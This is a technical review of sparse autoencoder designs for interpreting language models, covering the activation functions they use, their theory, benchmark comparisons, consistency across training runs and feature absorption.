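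The researchers tested this method on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from a layer of Gemma 2 9B. The method removed most of the high-frequency latents and made the reconstructions only slightly worse at the same L0. Automatic interpretability scores tended to improve when the researchers weighted each latent by its frequency, but showed no clear pattern when they weighted all latents equally.

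Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the change was an improvement. The penalty may only split a frequent, uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. Some high-frequency latents may also represent something real. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different high-frequency latents, but these latents spanned the same subspace, so they are probably not just accidents of training.

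Google has since adopted a penalty on high-frequency latents. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined it with a quadratic penalty around a target L0 to train SAEs on Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They kept the original bandwidth and initial threshold of 0.001.

Another response to the opposite pairs is to let one latent take both positive and negative values. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) introduces BiJumpReLU, an SAE of this kind with thresholds on both sides of zero, which are also trained with a straight-through estimator. However, learning two-sided thresholds can be unstable. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that training collapsed for a gated version at one site in SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model. The problem arose through dead latents. Every run that reset their thresholds when reviving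 them avoided the collapse, while every run without these resets became at least partly unstable.

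## What each activation function assumes about the data

The activation functions of the standard, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all solve the same small problem, each with a different penalty. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proved this using the proximal operator, a tool from optimisation.

### One step of an older algorithm

The proximal operator of a cost R takes a vector u and returns the best compromise between staying close to u and keeping the cost low. In symbols, it returns the vector v that minimises

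½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

If R charges for active latents, the small entries of u aren't worth their cost and become zero. Zhu and colleagues worked out the result for three costs, each of which also rules out negative values:

- If R is the sum of the values (the L1 cost), the operator subtracts λ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero. This is a ReLU with an offset of −λ.
- If R is the number of nonzero values (the L0 cost), the operator keeps every entry above √(2λ) at full size and sets the rest to zero. This is a JumpReLU.
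- If R is zero for vectors with at most k nonzero values and infinite for all others, the operator keeps the k largest entries. This is TopK.

For example, for u = (1.2, 0.3, 0.1), the L1 cost with λ = 0.2 gives (1.0, 0.1, 0), the L0 cost with λ = 0.02 gives (1.2, 0.3, 0), and TopK with k = 1 gives (1.2, 0, 0). The JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) here rather than the √λ derived earlier only because this formula halves the squared distance. Trained SAEs are slightly more flexible than the lemma's setup because each latent learns its own offset or threshold, as if it had its own λ.

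The proximal operator is half of a classical method for sparse coding, the task of finding the best sparse list of values z for an input when the dictionary is fixed. Each round of the method first moves z in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, then applies the proximal operator to make z sparse again. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first round gives

z = prox(Dᵀ(x − b))

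where the columns of D are the decoder directions and b is the decoder's offset. An SAE encoder has the same form, except that training can choose its matrix and offset freely. It therefore performs one round of the classical method and stops.

If the decoder directions are all at right angles and have length 1, one round gives the exact answer. If they overlap, later rounds correct the interference. In the earlier example of three directions 120° apart, with the input 2d₁ + 2d₂ and no penalty or offsets, the overlap halves both values, so the first round gives 1 and 1 and reconstructs half the input. The second round uses the missing half to raise both values to 1.5, the third raises them to 1.75, and later rounds bring them closer to 2.

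Training the encoder matrix separately can fix only some of this. If the first latent's encoder row tilts until it is orthogonal to d₂, the latent outputs the correct value of 2 for this input. But it then outputs 0 for 2d₁ + 2d₃, because the tilt doubles the interference from d₃.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that encoders with several rounds would be more accurate but take more compute, and leave them to future work. Gated SAEs would probably gain less from extra rounds than standard SAEs, since gated encoders already came closer to the accuracy of gradient pursuit.

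### Which concepts each function can separate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines what each activation function implies about how concepts are arranged in a model's activations. A latent is monosemantic only if the inputs that activate it are the ones that contain its concept. The activation function limits the shape of this set of inputs, and therefore which concepts a latent can match.

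A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the input's coordinates exceeds a cutoff. The inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept's activations from those of all other concepts, which is impossible when the other concepts' activations surround them.

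In a TopK SAE without an encoder offset, doubling an input's distance from b_dec in the same direction doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the direction determines which latents are selected. TopK therefore suits concepts that lie in different directions from b_dec, but it can't assign different latents to two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances.

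TopK also uses k latents for every input, which works best if all concepts have the same intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which a concept's activations vary). Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that intrinsic dimension differs between concepts. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which requires two dimensions, while other concepts seem to need only one.

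They tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for one concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every point in a cluster and on no others. Missed points and false alarms lower it.

In the first experiment, the clusters lay in two dimensions at different distances from the origin. A straight line could separate the outer clusters from the rest, but not the inner ones. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster, but none scored above 0.5 for an inner one. The theory predicts this failure. TopK's scores were similar and fairly low for both clusters, so its more flexible regions helped little with the inner one.

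The second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, k = 8 was enough. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters at nearly all settings. BatchTopK would avoid TopK's problem in principle, since its number of active latents varies between inputs.

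Hindupur and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers they trained on an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. TopK SAEs needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs isolated some parts of speech less well than others.

### Measuring distance instead of direction

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that makes neither assumption. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the space of activations. The latent's score is −λ times the squared distance from the input to its prototype, so latents with the nearest prototypes score highest. A function called sparsemax then converts the scores into latent values by subtracting the same threshold τ from every score and replacing negative results with zero. It chooses τ so that the values sum to 1.

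Suppose λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 4. The scores are −1, −1.5 and −4, τ is −1.75, and the values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the second squared distance were 3, τ would be −2 and only the first latent would be active, with a value of 1. The number of active latents depends on the input. The region that activates a latent can also be bounded on all sides, so it can fit a cluster surrounded by other clusters.

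SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 for the inner and outer clusters, and for the parts of speech. Hindupur and colleagues also trained all four designs on activations from the vision model DINOv2, using photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's latents matched the classes best, with an F1 of 1 for a few of them, including French horns and gas pumps.

These tests suit SpaDE because each input belongs to exactly one cluster or class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a language model's activation vector usually contains several concepts at once. SpaDE's latent values always sum to 1, so if a second concept activates its own latent, the first latent's value must fall even if its concept is just as strong as before. The vision SAEs also had only 200 latents, fewer than the number of coordinates in the activation vector. Image classes are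 also coarse, so a latent that responds only to fur would score badly as a detector of springer spaniels, although it might be monosemantic.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single design suits all data and that researchers should choose one that fits the geometry of the concepts. But researchers usually don't know this geometry, and they train SAEs partly to discover it.

### Allowing negative values

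The three regularizers in the lemma all rule out negative values. Zhu and colleagues removed this restriction from TopK to make AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. A latent can then represent one concept with positive values and the opposite concept with negative ones, whereas a TopK SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder directions. In one example, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

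AbsTopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most levels of sparsity on four language models. Zhu and colleagues also ran six tests of how useful the latents are, on two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and was behind in seven, although they write that it was ahead throughout.

One of its clearest leads was in a test of whether an SAE can separate concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. On one layer of Qwen3-4B it scored 0.35, against 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. These SAEs were unusually dense, with k at about a tenth of the activation vector's length (256 for Qwen3-4B), so the lead may differ at an L0 of 32 or 64.

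AbsTopK also did well at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Zhu and colleagues used it to make models refuse harmful requests. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, AbsTopK and TopK improved safety by about the same amount, but AbsTopK lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 52.2 to 51.3, while TopK lowered it to 49.1.

The drawback is that opposite directions don't always have opposite meanings. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated concepts in opposite directions because the concepts were rarely active together. AbsTopK could merge such a pair into a single polysemantic latent. It isn't clear how often this happens, because Zhu and colleagues doubted the reliability of automatic interpretability scores and left them out.

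### Letting each input set its own threshold

In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to remove TopK's assumption that every input needs the same number of active latents. Their encoder uses sparsemax, as SpaDE does, but scores latents by inner products instead of distances. It also borrows the structure of transformer attention. Each latent has one learned vector, which two shared matrices turn into the latent's encoder row and decoder direction. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty and no k.

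With sparsemax, the number of active latents depends on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5 give values of 0.75 and 0.25, so both latents are active. If the encoder's weights double, the scores become 4.0 and 3.0, the values become 1 and 0, and only one latent is active. Training therefore sets the sparsity through the scale of the weights, and a researcher can't choose L0 in advance. Sparsemax is also a form of soft thresholding, which distorts the relative sizes of values. The original scores have a ratio of 4 to 3, but their values have a ratio of 3 to 1.

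Wang and colleagues trained a sparsemax SAE on the image model CLIP, with 49,152 latents and an average of 24 active per input. They reconstructed activations using only the ten latents most often active for each image class, then measured how well CLIP could still classify the images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 22% for a standard SAE, 28% for BatchTopK, 35% for JumpReLU, 40% for sparsemax without the attention structure, and 42% for the full sparsemax design. The activation function therefore accounts for most of the gain over the standard SAE. With 50 latents per class, however, BatchTopK nearly matched sparsemax, at 58% compared with 60%.

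The results on text are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents, the normalised error was 0.004 for sparsemax and 0.010 for a TopK SAE with k = 32. Wang and colleagues don't give the sparsemax SAE's L0 in this test, so it may have been more accurate only because more of its latents were active. The TopK baseline's error also rose from 0.014 to 0.059 when the width doubled from 3,072 to 6,144, although extra latents should reduce the error.

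### Learning the shape of the function

All these designs fix the form of the activation function before training. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Yu, 2026) learns it during training. Its activation function is a ratio of two polynomials with trainable coefficients, with negative outputs set to zero. It can closely approximate a ReLU, and a JumpReLU everywhere except right at the jump. All latents share one activation function, so the design adds at most about 20 parameters to the SAE.

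Yin and Yu start from a finished SAE, fit the curve to its existing activation function, and then fine-tune all the weights for 2,000 steps. For Gemma 2 2B, this takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. The table compares TopK SAEs with the rational SAEs made from them, at the same L0:

| Model | Width | L0 | Error, TopK | Error, rational | Live latents, TopK | Live latents, rational |
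|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 4,096 | 20 | 0.0311 | 0.0309 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4,096 | 40 | 0.0250 | 0.0247 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 65,536 | 20 | 0.0235 | 0.0236 | 90.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 20 | 2.758 | 2.749 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 20 | 2.123 | 2.122 | 87.3% | 69.2% |

The errors are unnormalised squared distances, so they aren't comparable between models. At the smaller width, the learned function reduced the error by 0.6% and 1.2% on Pythia and by 0.3% on Gemma. On Gemma at an L0 of 40, the error fell from 2.405 to 2.390 (0.6%). At the larger width and an L0 of 20, the error hardly changed, but many more latents were dead.

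The gains over standard ReLU SAEs were much larger. On Pythia with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 45, the error fell by a quarter, from 0.0368 to 0.0275. That is still worse than the original TopK SAE, which had an error of 0.0250 with an L0 of 40.

The small gains over TopK suggest that keeping active values at full size is close to the best one shared curve can do. The test isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuning covered only about 8 million tokens and used an L1 penalty, which may have cancelled part of the gain. A learned curve can't remove the limitation that Hindupur and colleagues identified in ReLU and JumpReLU. Each latent's value still depends on a single weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so the regions that activate it still have flat, parallel boundaries.

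## How the designs compare in measurements

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well in most measurements, as might be expected from designs that all keep active values at close to full size. Their ranking changes from study to study. All three are clearly more accurate than standard SAEs at the same sparsity.

### Accuracy at the same sparsity

Google DeepMind built the gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and OpenAI adapted TopK to language models. Each company's newest design matched or beat the others in that company's own comparison.

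Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared TopK with standard, ProLU and gated SAEs. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than the standard and ProLU SAEs at the same L0, and about the same error as the gated SAEs. Its advantage over standard SAEs grew with the number of latents.

In "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", TopK's advantage was larger when the reconstructions were put into the language model and the damage to its predictions was measured. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK did the least damage of the designs tested, and the paper reports similar results on GPT-4. At an L0 of 128, TopK also did less damage than other designs with the same reconstruction error. Two SAEs can therefore have equal reconstruction error but differ in how much the missing part of the activation matters to the model.

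Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind compared JumpReLU with TopK and gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. They mainly measured how much the model's prediction loss rose with an SAE in place. At the same L0, JumpReLU was consistently better than the gated design and as good as TopK or slightly better. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over the existing methods, partly because it is more efficient to train.

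Dead latents probably don't explain why JumpReLU SAEs outperform gated ones. At layer 20, about 40% of the latents in gated SAEs trained with the original loss were dead, while TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents. But gated SAEs trained with the length-weighted penalty, which avoids this problem, were only about as accurate as those trained with the original loss.

Anthropic tested TopK and gated SAEs in June 2024. It had developed neither design, so it had less of a stake in the result. The two performed similarly, and both were much more accurate than standard SAEs at the same L0. The team had spent less effort tuning them than tuning its standard SAEs, and left out OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents. Anthropic described the results as preliminary, and they don't cover JumpReLU SAEs, which came out later.

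A more recent comparison found no difference in accuracy between JumpReLU and BatchTopK, the version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained both on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the same data, 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Each explained 85.2% of the variance in the activations.

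### High-frequency latents

The designs differ more in how often their latents are active. Anthropic counted the frequent latents in four of its SAEs:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with k = 20 had about seven times as many latents above 1% as the gated SAE, although its L0 was about half the gated SAE's. The gated SAE had slightly fewer latents above 1% than the standard SAE, but many more between 0.1% and 1%.

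Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and that JumpReLU SAEs had no more of them than TopK SAEs. With a cutoff of 1%, gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. Most of the frequent latents in gated SAEs are therefore active on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

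Even in the least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of latents (at most 79 of about 131,000) were active on more than 10% of tokens. But 79 latents each active on 10% of tokens add about 8 to the average L0, which is a noticeable share when L0 is below 100.

Researchers disagree about whether these high-frequency latents are a fault. Anthropic considered them a problem only at high L0, because it found dozens of largely uninterpretable ones in a TopK SAE with k = 100 but not in one with k = 20. It therefore advised aiming for a lower L0, which the new designs can reach without a larger error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, though this tendency was weaker in sparser SAEs.

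Later evidence suggests that many high-frequency latents reflect something stable in the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* had found that they span the same subspace in different training runs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) compared individual latents. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starting points and paired latents across runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The 33 most frequent latents, which were active on between 2.7% and 59% of tokens, had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

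This consistency doesn't make frequent latents interpretable, since a latent can appear in every run and still respond to a mixture of concepts.

High-frequency latents may account for some of JumpReLU's accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs could already be close to the best accuracy possible without these latents. If so, removing them from a JumpReLU SAE would lower its accuracy towards that of a gated SAE. When Smith and colleagues later penalised high-frequency latents, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. But JumpReLU's lead was small, so this result doesn't rule the idea out.

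### Ratings of interpretability

Human raters have found no clear difference between the designs. In DeepMind's original study of gated SAEs, raters judged 342 latents from gated and standard SAEs without knowing which design each came from. They rated each latent as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or uninterpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.060), which is weak evidence that they are more interpretable.

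Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the test with gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They chose 81 SAEs, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150 for each design, layer and site. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. The three designs received similar ratings, but 135 ratings per design are too few to detect a modest difference. If raters found half of one design's latents interpretable, another design's share would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

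Anthropic scored 100 latents on two five-point scales, also without knowing which SAE each came from. One scale measured how consistently a latent followed a pattern, and the other measured how complex that pattern was, from a single token up to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". The team found no discernible difference between the designs. However, it had hidden the weakest activations from the raters, because seeing them would have revealed the design. The test therefore left out the activations that differed most between designs.

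Automated scores cover many more latents. In the usual method, a language model writes a description of a latent from text that activates it. A language model then uses the description to predict the latent's values, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but scores varied much more within each design than between designs. The averages also combined SAEs with very different L0 values.

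Anthropic scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs on how well their activations could be predicted. Its gated SAE and its TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE that was sparser but had a much larger reconstruction error. Anthropic warns that the task may be easier for the newer designs because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

Gao and colleagues used a method that takes less compute and describes each latent as a set of short token patterns, in which some positions can match any token. They compared TopK with standard SAEs of the same width and similar L0. The patterns for TopK latents matched over 1.5 times as large a share of the latents' activations and were only slightly more likely to match text that didn't activate the latent. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. This is the clearest advantage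 in any of these interpretability tests, but it is only over standard SAEs, not gated or JumpReLU SAEs.

### Benchmarks based on tasks

Accuracy and readable descriptions don't show whether an SAE is useful for studying or changing a model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues therefore built *SAEBench* (2025), which combines measures of accuracy and interpretability with tests of specific tasks, and used it to compare seven designs. The task-based tests include:

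- **Sparse probing:** how well one latent, or a few, can predict a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review.
- **RAVEL:** whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, a researcher might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue without harming its use of the intended one.
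- **Targeted probe perturbation:** whether deleting the latents for one class leaves the model's information about other classes intact.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing latents can remove knowledge of one subject without harming performance on others.

The benchmark also measures absorption, in which other latents take over part of a concept that should belong to one latent.

Korznikov and colleagues describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art on *SAEBench*. In their own runs on Gemma 2 2B, the two designs scored almost the same, with BatchTopK at 0.721 and JumpReLU at 0.704 on sparse probing, and 0.720 and 0.722 on RAVEL. Retraining with different random seeds changed the probing scores by about 0.03 and the RAVEL scores by about 0.05, so chance could easily explain the gaps. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how reliable such metrics are in general.

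*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu et al., July 2026) suggests that the rest of the training recipe can matter more than the activation function. The researchers studied latents that respond to a single word and its close variants, which are easy to match between SAEs because two latents for the same word should represent the same concept. They deleted each latent's contribution and measured how far the word fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

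Cho and colleagues first compared 627 matched pairs of latents on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. Deleting latents from BatchTopK SAEs had a larger effect than deleting latents from Google's JumpReLU SAEs, but the SAEs also differed in their training data, width and other respects. They then compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the activation function. Here, deleting JumpReLU latents had the larger effect. They conclude that the activation function can't explain the first result, which leaves the other differences as possible causes.

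The reversal is only suggestive, because the two comparisons used different versions of TopK and the second covered only 142 latents in a single layer, with a p-value of 0.036. A larger effect isn't necessarily better, since it may only mean that fewer other latents carry the same information. In a separate comparison of eight designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, between 0.92% and 0.99% of latents responded to a single word, so the design made almost no difference to that share.

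The choice of training data can change benchmark scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs either on a random sample of activations or on a sample chosen to be as spread out as possible. The spread-out sample gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but worse reconstructions. Someone comparing designs trained on different data could easily mistake such an effect for a difference between activation functions.

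### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Good benchmark scores may not even require an SAE to learn most of its parts. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested this by setting some parts to random values and restricting how much training could change them. They made three versions of each design:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each decoder direction can change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
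- With a **frozen encoder**, the encoder directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. Random guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
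| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

On automated interpretability, the BatchTopK SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs "match" trained ones, and that current metrics can't be used to certify that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

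Across three model layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so "match" is too strong a word for many of these results.

The SAEs with restricted decoders are also only partly random, because their encoders could still learn freely. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so high scores on these two tests don't show that a random SAE can pass them. Even the soft-frozen decoder has considerable freedom, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction that is perpendicular to that starting point.

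Freezing the encoder at random values is a harder test, and it does lower the scores. Only about 30% of latents in the frozen-encoder BatchTopK SAE scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Its sparse probing score was 0.138 above chance, compared with 0.221 for the fully trained SAE, so it still kept more than half of the trained SAE's advantage. With tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

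These results make small differences between designs hard to interpret. If learning the encoder directions raises a probing score by only 0.08, a 0.02 difference between two designs is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one captures more of the model's concepts.

Synthetic data allows a more direct test, because the researchers know the true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 concepts, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They tested TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

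When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 concepts. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 concepts, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered about as few. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

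Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit didn't match the data exactly, because the number of active concepts typically varied by four or five between inputs. JumpReLU's poor result may partly reflect its settings, because *SynthSAEBench* found that JumpReLU worked well on synthetic data when its bandwidth was much wider. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations. On Gemma 2 2B, partly random SAEs were about as competitive with fully trained ones for TopK as for the other designs.

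### Whether the same latents appear in every run

Researchers can test an SAE trained on a real model by training it again and seeing whether the same latents appear, since they can't check it against the true concepts. A latent that appears in only one run may reflect that run more than the model.

Song and colleagues compared how consistent the latents of seven designs were between training runs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. They matched the latents of two runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of their decoder directions, ignoring sign. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest averages, with about 0.80 for TopK, and gated SAEs came close. Standard SAEs did worse, partly because many of their latents were rarely active and matched poorly. The researchers chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so the designs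 didn't necessarily have the same L0.

The measure seems to reflect meaning. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions of matched TopK latents on a scale from 1 to 10. The 83% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the few pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK. Suppose every input is a sum of exactly k concepts, and different combinations of k directions never give the same vector. If the inputs are varied enough, only one dictionary can reconstruct them all perfectly with k latents each, apart from changes to the order and scale of its directions. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the right width is unknown. In one synthetic test with twice as many latents as concepts, each TopK SAE matched the true concepts with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched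 each other at only 0.77, because the extra latents allow several equally good dictionaries.

The study by Ghosh and colleagues appears to contradict the ranking of the designs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of the same latent in the larger run. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

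| Training tokens | Recovered latents, standard | Recovered latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The standard SAEs may have done better here for reasons other than their design. Some had more than 1,000 active latents per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160. The runs also differed in the amount of data rather than the random seed. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of a JumpReLU SAE stayed close to their random starting values early in training, so some of the overlap may come from a shared start. Song and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to which designs find the same latents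 independently.

Ghosh and colleagues show that an SAE can score well long before its dictionary has settled. SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the model's prediction loss as those trained on 500 million, and their sparse probing scores were close. Yet only 2% of the BatchTopK latents met the strict test for recovery.

### Designs in public collections

Most people who use SAEs download them instead of training their own, so the designs chosen for a few large collections affect many users. Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both use JumpReLU, as does the collection that He, Wang and colleagues trained on Qwen3. According to Cho and colleagues, the SAEs in Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. None of these collections uses gated SAEs.

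Google's choice of JumpReLU fits its own comparison, in which JumpReLU was at least as accurate as TopK and took less compute to train. JumpReLU is also convenient after training because each latent has a fixed threshold, so a user can compute one latent's value without ranking it against all the others. This may be why Llama Scope converted its TopK SAEs to JumpReLU.

The conversion can affect later research. Cho and colleagues first looked for single-word latents by comparing how strongly each latent responded to different tokens. They found almost none in Llama Scope, which they attribute to how the conversion changes latent values. When they instead compared decoder directions with the model's token embeddings, they found 2,872 such latents in Llama 3.1 8B.

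## Mixed latents that remain after shrinkage is fixed

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs give active latents values of about the right size, but this doesn't make the latents monosemantic. A latent may still be inactive on some inputs that contain its concept, or its decoder direction may include part of another concept. Researchers have described three ways this happens when concepts tend to occur together: absorption, hedging, and training with too low an L0. All three improve the quantities that training optimises, so a better activation function doesn't remove them.

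### Absorption

When a language model reads the word "short", its activation vector may contain two concepts: the word itself, and the fact that it starts with S. Call their directions t and s. Suppose that the directions are at right angles and have length 1, and that both concepts have the value 1, so the activation vector is s + t. An SAE can reconstruct this vector perfectly in two ways:

- It has one latent for each concept, and both are active with a value of 1.
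- The "short" latent has the decoder direction (s + t)/√2 and a value of √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent is inactive.

The second solution lowers the L1 penalty by 29%, from 2λ to 1.41λ. It lowers an L0 penalty more, by half, because only one latent is active instead of two. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the k places for another latent. Replacing the L1 penalty therefore doesn't remove the incentive to learn mixed latents.

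*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this fault feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general concept. It requires a hierarchy in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The general latent's encoder row can become s − t, which gives 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly s, so the decoder doesn't show that the latent misses "short".

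Absorption also occurred in an experiment with four artificial concepts and a standard SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the general concept's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both, and the specific concept's latent learned a decoder direction that mixed the two. The latents for the other two concepts stayed correct.

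They then looked for absorption in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. One SAE in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the first latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

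To check that this contribution matters, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and deleted one latent at a time. Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, deleting the latent had almost no effect.

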